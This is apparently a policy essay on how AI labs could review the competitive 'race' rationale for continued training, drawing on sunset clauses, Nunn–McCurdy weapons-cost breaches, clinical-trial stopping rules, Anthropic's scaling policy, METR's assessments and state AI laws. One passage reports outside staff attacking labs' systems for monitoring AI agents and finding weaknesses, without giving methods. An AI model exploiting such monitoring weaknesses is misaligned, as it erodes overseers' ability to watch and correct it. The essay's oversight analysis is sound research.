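A lab could most easily replace its rationale in the third row. To make that harder, different people should write the two parts, and the first group should file its estimate before it sees the second group's. The first group will still have read the news about the rival, so it should also have to justify any increase in B with evidence that was not available at the last renewal. The case should compare the lab's previous forecasts, including those of the rival's progress, with what happened.

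Keeping the race out of the first part is hard. A lab that argues it must train a new model or lose customers to OpenAI has already brought a competitor into it. The first part could count what the model would be worth to users, while the second would cover sales lost to a faster competitor. Some benefits would still be hard to place. For example, if another lab would soon develop the same medical tool, this lab's run only makes the tool available sooner, so its benefit, B, should be smaller.

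Underhill and Ayres describe a stricter version, called a conditional sunset, in which a law expires unless an evaluation finds that it works. A favorable evaluation can renew the law automatically or only allow legislators to renew it. The second version is safer for a lab because a run might pass every safety test even though it lost its main purpose when the rival disappeared.

### Contracts, deadlines and rivals

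A six-month approval fits badly with contracts for computing power that last for years. If the lab has to pay for its chips whether it trains or not, its managers can tell the directors at every renewal that stopping would waste the money. The rule should therefore forbid new contracts that extend past the expiry date unless the lab can cancel them or put the chips to other use. Suppliers would probably charge more for that flexibility. Underhill and Ayres note a similar drawback in energy policy, where expiring tax credits may discourage long-term investment in renewables. The rule would help least at a lab that had signed most of its contracts before adopting it.

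If the rule had an exception like the one for existing investigations, a lab could also get around the expiry date by starting its biggest run the day before its approval expired. The rule should instead cover every operation after the expiry date, whenever the run began. To stop a lab from dividing one large run into several small ones, the count of operations should include later stages of training and carry over when a new run builds on an earlier model.

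Renewing early is another way to avoid bad news. The directors should vote only in the last 30 days of an approval, on evidence no more than 60 days old. Early renewal caused confusion over one of the Iran emergencies, which President Obama renewed in January 2017, about two months before its March anniversary. The next notice did not come until March 2018. The Brennan Center says the emergency "technically lapsed" for two months, yet the government continued it as if it had never ended. A lab could prevent work from continuing after a lapse by programming its computing clusters to refuse large jobs without a current approval.

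A rival might benefit if the approval lapsed by accident. Suppose the directors have a 10 percent chance of missing each deadline through delay or deadlock. With two renewals a year, the chance of at least one accidental lapse is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. If they can grant themselves a single 30-day extension by simple majority, and again have a 10 percent chance of failing to decide in time, the annual chance falls to about 2 percent. The rules should not allow a second extension, because Congress's repeated short extensions show how easily extending a deadline can become routine.

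The lab's American competitors would be the first to benefit from a lapse. A law that gave every American lab the same expiry dates would remove that problem, but Chinese labs could still benefit. If a Chinese lab is close behind, though, the second part of the case for renewal should be strong enough to win it. A rival that hides its progress until the approval has lapsed and then speeds up is a harder problem. The directors could approve new runs as soon as they found out, so the lab would lose the time it took to detect the change and vote.

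Even then, the loss might be small, because research would continue during a short lapse that stopped only large training runs, as it did during Anthropic's pretraining delay. For the same reason, the lapse would do little to reduce the danger. A board that wanted a lapse to reduce the danger more would have to require approval for capability research too, and would then risk losing more of its lead.

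## Outside reviews that can force a decision

A review trigger is a measurable event, such as a cost overrun, that requires someone to re-examine a project soon afterward, whereas an expiry date arrives whether or not anything has changed. No trigger required General Groves to re-examine the atomic bomb project when he received the Alsos findings in 1944. An outside reviewer could have asked whether to stop, but only with access to those findings and a way to make officials respond.

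Reviewers can have three separate powers: access to a project's data, forecasts and staff; the right to publish their findings without the managers' permission; and the power to stop work, either through a veto or through a rule that halts it until someone in authority decides to resume it. Reviewers with only access can only advise the people they are checking. If they can publish but have seen little, they will mostly repeat what the managers told them.

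### When a weapon costs too much

Under the Nunn–McCurdy law of 1982, the Pentagon must tell Congress when a major weapons programme goes far over its estimated cost. The test compares the programme's unit cost (its cost divided by the number of weapons) with both the original estimate and the current one, which the Pentagon may have revised.

| Breach | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline | Consequence |
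|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% | The Pentagon notifies Congress |
| Critical | 25% | 50% | The programme ends unless the defence secretary certifies it |

Suppose a missile was originally meant to cost $100 million and the Pentagon has since raised the baseline to $120 million. The breach becomes critical at $150 million under either test, 25 percent over the current baseline or 50 percent over the original. Congress added the test against the original baseline in 2006 because the Pentagon could otherwise keep raising the current baseline and never exceed it by 25 percent.

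After a critical breach, the secretary must terminate the programme unless he or she certifies that it is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do the job acceptably, that the new cost estimates are reasonable, that it matters more than the programmes that will lose money to pay for it, and that its managers can control further costs. If the programme continues, the Pentagon must restructure it and withdraw its most recent development approval.

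Sentinel, the intercontinental missile meant to replace the Air Force's Minuteman III, went through this process in 2024. In January the Air Force reported that the unit cost had risen 37 percent, from $118 million to $162 million. The review that followed put the total cost at about $141 billion, 81 percent above the 2020 estimate. In July William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, certified the programme anyway. He said officials were aware of the costs, but also of "the very real threats we confront".

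The Pentagon withdrew Sentinel's approval and began to restructure the program. In 2025 the Air Force concluded it would have to dig new silos instead of reusing most of the old ones. In early 2026 it hoped to regain approval by the end of the year and field the first missiles in the early 2030s. The breach made Sentinel's problems public and changed its schedule and design, but did not end the program.

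A weapon is essential only if the threat it is meant to counter is serious, so the first part of the certification depends on the race rationale. However, the law doesn't require evidence that the threat is still as serious as it was when the programme began. In the earlier rule, cost growth reduces B, the benefits minus what remains to be spent, and the secretary can offset this by declaring pL large without estimating it.

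That declaration may well be right for Sentinel. Russia has been replacing its old missiles, China has built hundreds of new silos, and Congress has barred the Pentagon from deploying fewer than 400 ICBMs. But the Pentagon was certifying its own missile, and it could have signed the same certificate even if the threat had shrunk.

In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, counted 74 breaches by 47 programmes since 1997. The Pentagon has ended at least four programmes after critical breaches: a naval missile defence system in 2001, an armed reconnaissance helicopter in 2008, a presidential helicopter in 2009 and a radio for ground vehicles in 2011. Many of the 74 breaches were classed as significant rather than critical, so these figures don't give a cancellation rate, but most programmes clearly survive. The law may also lead managers to cut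 costs or quietly drop a weapon to avoid a breach, which this count would not include.

### When a drug does harm

Large clinical trials often have a monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians who are independent of the drug's maker. The committee can compare the treatment groups while the trial is running, but the company and the treating doctors usually can't, so people with a stake in the result can't react to an early trend. The committee recommends whether to continue the trial, but the sponsor normally makes the final decision.

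Checking a trial's results repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. Researchers commonly call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time. This corresponds to a z-score (the difference between the groups in standard errors) above 1.96 or below -1.96. If a committee applies this limit at each of five equally spaced looks, a drug with no effect has about a 14 percent chance of crossing it at least once. That is lower than the 23 percent chance across five separate trials because each look includes all the earlier data.

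To keep the total at 5 percent, the committee can set its limits before the trial begins. In the method that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, the limit at look k of five is

z = 2.04 × √(5/k)

| Look | Share of data | Stop if z is above | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
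| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

A z-score of 2.5 at the second look would count as significant in a single test, but here the committee would let the trial continue. It would stop the trial if the score were 2.5 at the fourth look. Committees also use judgement, and many accept weaker evidence for stopping a trial because the drug is harmful than for declaring the drug successful.

In 1989 a monitoring committee's findings ended part of a trial of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Doctors widely believed that suppressing these beats would save lives, and the researchers enrolled only patients whose heartbeats had responded to treatment. By the time the trial stopped two of the drugs, 7.7 percent of the patients taking them had died, compared with 3.0 percent of those taking a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats as intended, but doctors were wrong to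 expect that this would save lives. An AI model could likewise pass a safety test after the race rationale for building it had failed.

Reviewers of a race rationale could set limits in advance, as drug trials do, particularly if they check a rival's progress every quarter. But they would need different limits, because a drug's true effect is normally assumed to stay the same throughout a trial, so old data remain relevant, while a rival may fall back in March and catch up by June. Reviewers would have to give recent evidence more weight, leaving them with less data at each review.

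### When lenders hide bad loans

People under review may also change what they report. *Banking on Commitment*, a 2002 study by Gerry McNamara, Henry Moon and Philip Bromiley, examined how a large bank tried to stop its lenders from putting more money into bad loans. The bank gave each borrower a risk rating, and a poor enough rating brought closer monitoring of the loan or a new decision-maker. But these measures made lenders reluctant to give a struggling borrower the rating that would trigger them.

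A review that can force a shutdown can fix fewer problems than one that only gives advice, because staff may report less to it. Suppose staff report 90 percent of problems to an advisory review, and its advice fixes half of those. The review then fixes 45 percent of all problems. If reports lead to a shutdown instead, and staff report only half of all problems, the review fixes 40 percent of the total even if shutdowns fix 80 percent of the problems reported.

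A lab's equivalent of a risk rating is its own finding that a model has crossed a threshold. The bank's experience supports letting outsiders read the underlying data instead of waiting for that finding. There is still reason to keep the consequences, because in the example a shutdown would fix 72 percent of all problems if staff reported as much as before.

### Anthropic's reviewers and its trust

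Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the company's responsible scaling officer approve the report and make the final decision on what to develop or release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

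Anthropic has promised to get an outside review of a report when it covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated research and the public version omits something important. The reviewer receives an almost unredacted copy and may publish criticism, but not confidential information. Anthropic sends the copy within a week of giving the report to the board and trust, and asks for comments within another 30 days. The public could therefore wait 37 days after the decision to read an independent opinion. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review finished before the board and trust begin theirs.

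Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an external review of any risk report, in public or in private, and it must approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not used this power on the August report. The trust can also vote to replace directors, but that is a slow way to stop a training run.

The trust's most direct power is its vote, alongside the board's, on any risk report that relies heavily on the risks other developers create anyway. The policy doesn't specify what happens if the trust refuses, but the natural reading is that the decision cannot stand. The weak point is that the executives who want to go ahead also write the case for doing so, and can avoid the extra vote by understating the importance of the argument about competitors.

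### METR's assessments

METR has the longest public record of any outside evaluator at the frontier labs. The terms of its reviews of Anthropic have varied considerably.

In September, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication of the review but made no redactions. In November, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had sole control over the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact evidence.

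The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on that assessment between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

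METR estimated, using its best public measure, that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

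Anthropic's threshold of 2 lies well inside these ranges. Researchers running a clinical trial choose the main analysis before they see the data. Anthropic and METR had not agreed in advance which calculation would count, so either could have defended a figure above or below the threshold in good faith.

METR also questioned how Anthropic had described the acceleration in its August risk report. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that calling it roughly twofold would have been more informative than Anthropic's public statement that it was "not yet by a factor of 2". In May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small and badly framed staff survey.

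These criticisms are good evidence that METR is willing to embarrass a company that gives it access, but it is less clear that they changed any decision. Anthropic declared its threshold met five days after the November assessment came out, but the assessment may not have prompted this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic had already told investors that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the published evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's questions since August may have influenced the company before METR published anything, but outsiders cannot tell.

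The review also came late. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) covered the August report on the 14th, and METR's review of the report's section on automated research appeared about 12 weeks later. In that time, a lab working at twice its old pace makes as much progress as it used to make in nearly six months.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Evaluators who work inside a lab can see problems earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator. The argument still seems right, since a lab's own staff may use a model for months before anyone outside can test it.

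On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The company can still require the team to leave out some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and says that the company is talking to Hugging Face, one of the victims of the summer's incidents.

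Shorter visits have also produced useful results. METR's *Updates* report that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR and the research group Redwood each sent one person to do the same at OpenAI for three weeks, with similar results. Labs can fix such weaknesses without slowing down, which may help explain why they let outsiders look for them.

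### The White House accord and the law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the accord calls for. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure someone fixes the problems.

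The accord gives a fairly wide group access to information and makes a board committee responsible for acting on what the auditors find. But it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only a start.

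Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to publish a report when they release a new model. They must tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law protects certain employees who report dangers. It does not require an outside audit or let the state halt a training run.

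The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. The duty to follow a published framework could still matter, because it turns some promises into legal obligations. Anthropic says in its scaling policy that it handles the requirements of laws like SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. California could therefore probably penalise the company for breaking a promise in those frameworks, but not one that appears only in the scaling policy, such as the promise to delay when it is in the lead.

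New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power. The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it from the European market. But the power to stop sales doesn't cover a model that a lab trains in America and uses only for its own research.

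The sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws evidently consider them insufficient. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (September 2026), Bores, Gounardes and colleagues asked the labs to negotiate a common framework for pacing that third parties could verify. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants a federal law that leaves states free to go further in most areas and keeps companies liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care.

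| Reviewer | What it can see | What it can publish | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, under Nunn–McCurdy | The whole programme | Findings to Congress | The programme, but it can also certify it |
| Trial monitoring committee | Results by treatment group | Little until the trial or treatment ends | Nothing directly, though sponsors usually follow its advice |
| Reviewer of Anthropic's risk reports | An almost unredacted report | Criticism, without confidential details | Nothing |
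| METR's embedded team | Much of what an employee sees | Conclusions, with some evidence redacted | Nothing |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk reports and briefings | An outside review, if it requests one | A decision that relies heavily on rivals' risks |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Controls and monitoring | No public report required | Nothing |
| California, under SB 53 | Incident reports and risk summaries | Anonymised yearly summaries | Nothing, though it can seek fines |
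| European Commission | Models it asks to evaluate | Its decisions | Sales in the European Union |

### Who reviews the race rationale?

Nearly all these reviewers examine whether a model or a lab is dangerous. METR has studied acceleration, misbehaviour by AI agents and the quality of monitoring. The accord covers models' capabilities and alignment, and the state laws cover catastrophic risks and incidents. These reviewers are estimating R in the earlier rule, but nobody outside the labs has a duty to estimate pL, the harm that continuing is supposed to prevent.

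Anthropic's policy comes closest to filling this gap. Each risk report must explain whether the benefits of going ahead justify the dangers, including any argument that relies on competitors. An outside reviewer may dispute any important claim in the report, and so could challenge the race rationale. But Anthropic selects reviewers for their experience with dangerous AI capabilities, which gives them little knowledge of Chinese chip production or the Chinese government's intentions.

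A proper review would need people with different skills to estimate how far behind each named rival is, check whether it has accepted limits, and judge how much the lab's own speed affects the rival's chance of winning. Intelligence agencies know the most about Chinese labs, but they belong to a government that has told American labs to stay ahead. Making them solely responsible would recreate Groves's position on a larger scale. A panel of intelligence officials, independent forecasters and people with no stake in American AI companies would be harder to steer, especially if each member had to publish a separate estimate.

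METR may already be a suitable reviewer for the race between American labs. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An evaluator with access to several labs could check claims about each lab that the others cannot check themselves. If Anthropic argued that it had to continue because a careless competitor was close behind, the evaluator could say whether this was true without revealing the competitor's secrets. It could also tell each lab whether the others had kept to an agreed pause.

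That would require a new agreement, because each company presumably shares its data for a narrower purpose. It would also require legal advice, since competition law limits what rivals may learn about one another's plans through an intermediary. It would not show what Chinese labs were doing. But much of the uncertainty that now favours continuing development is about American competitors, and an evaluator could reduce it without waiting for an agreement with China.

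### Independence and secrecy

Critics doubt that METR can restrain a lab. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR says that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

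Anthropic's rules for reviewing its risk reports partly answer this objection. They exclude organisations with a financial interest in the company and individuals with a relative, partner or housemate there, but not friends of staff or people who might want a job at Anthropic later. METR also doesn't depend on fees from the labs, since it raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in the six months to August. Its published criticism suggests that the friendships have not silenced it, though they could influence which questions it asks.

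Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. Amodei defended embedded evaluators by comparing them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. A bank cannot remove its supervisors, but Anthropic could withdraw METR's access and would mainly harm its own reputation. Six people is also a small team for a company that trains several large models at once. The comparison would hold if a law gave the evaluators a right to stay, as Amodei now proposes.

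Secrecy limits even a well-staffed and independent reviewer. METR says that some of Anthropic's redactions are hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. It was allowed to say that the company had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's account of it.

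A second reviewer, such as an agency or another evaluator, could reduce that dependence by reading the same secret evidence and publishing only whether it agreed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena the full assessment, a proposal he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests. A second team can at least check the method of a repeatable test when it can't see all the data.

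Wider access to a lab's secrets means that a rival might steal them from more people. METR, an outside reviewer, reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its internet systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. If a lab's methods reached China through a theft from a reviewer, the review would have strengthened the threat that the lab used to justify its speed.

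### The case against a veto

The behaviour of the bank's lenders is the strongest practical reason not to fix these weaknesses by letting reviewers stop a project outright. A lab's researchers may be less frank with an evaluator who can shut down their work than with one who can only publish. Access to raw data helps, but data about AI research are hard to interpret without the people who produced them.

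Reviewers also have an incentive to be too cautious. People will blame them if they approve a model that causes a disaster, but few will notice the benefits lost when they block a safe one. If the race is real, a mistaken veto could let a worse rival win, and an unelected private organisation would have made that choice. A lab's directors are biased the other way because they profit from going ahead, so moving the whole decision from one group to the other would replace one bias with another.

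The reviewer could instead have the power to force a decision. If a panel found that a named rival had fallen more than nine months behind, or had accepted limits that others can verify, the lab's board would have 30 days to publish a reply. The reply would state whether the project still passes the earlier rule and give the board's own estimates of pL, B and R. If the board missed the deadline, the lab could not start new large training runs until the board replied. If the board chose to continue, a body without a financial stake, such as the trust, would have to agree.

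This proposal borrows Nunn–McCurdy's presumption that a project ends unless someone defends it, but doesn't let the people who run the project certify it. It also requires numbers, whereas the Pentagon can simply write "essential". A false alarm would take up some of the directors' time and, if they were slow, delay training by a few weeks. The panel should set its measures in advance. If it checks often, it should require stronger evidence, as clinical trial committees do, because frequent checks make false alarms more likely.

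A board could still write a poor reply, and a trust could approve it out of loyalty or fear of losing to a competitor. Publishing the estimates would at least let outsiders compare them with what happened later. Anthropic could introduce the procedure tomorrow by amending its policy, but its board could remove it just as quickly. Putting it in the company's charter would make it harder to remove, and a law that applied to every American lab would make it harder still.
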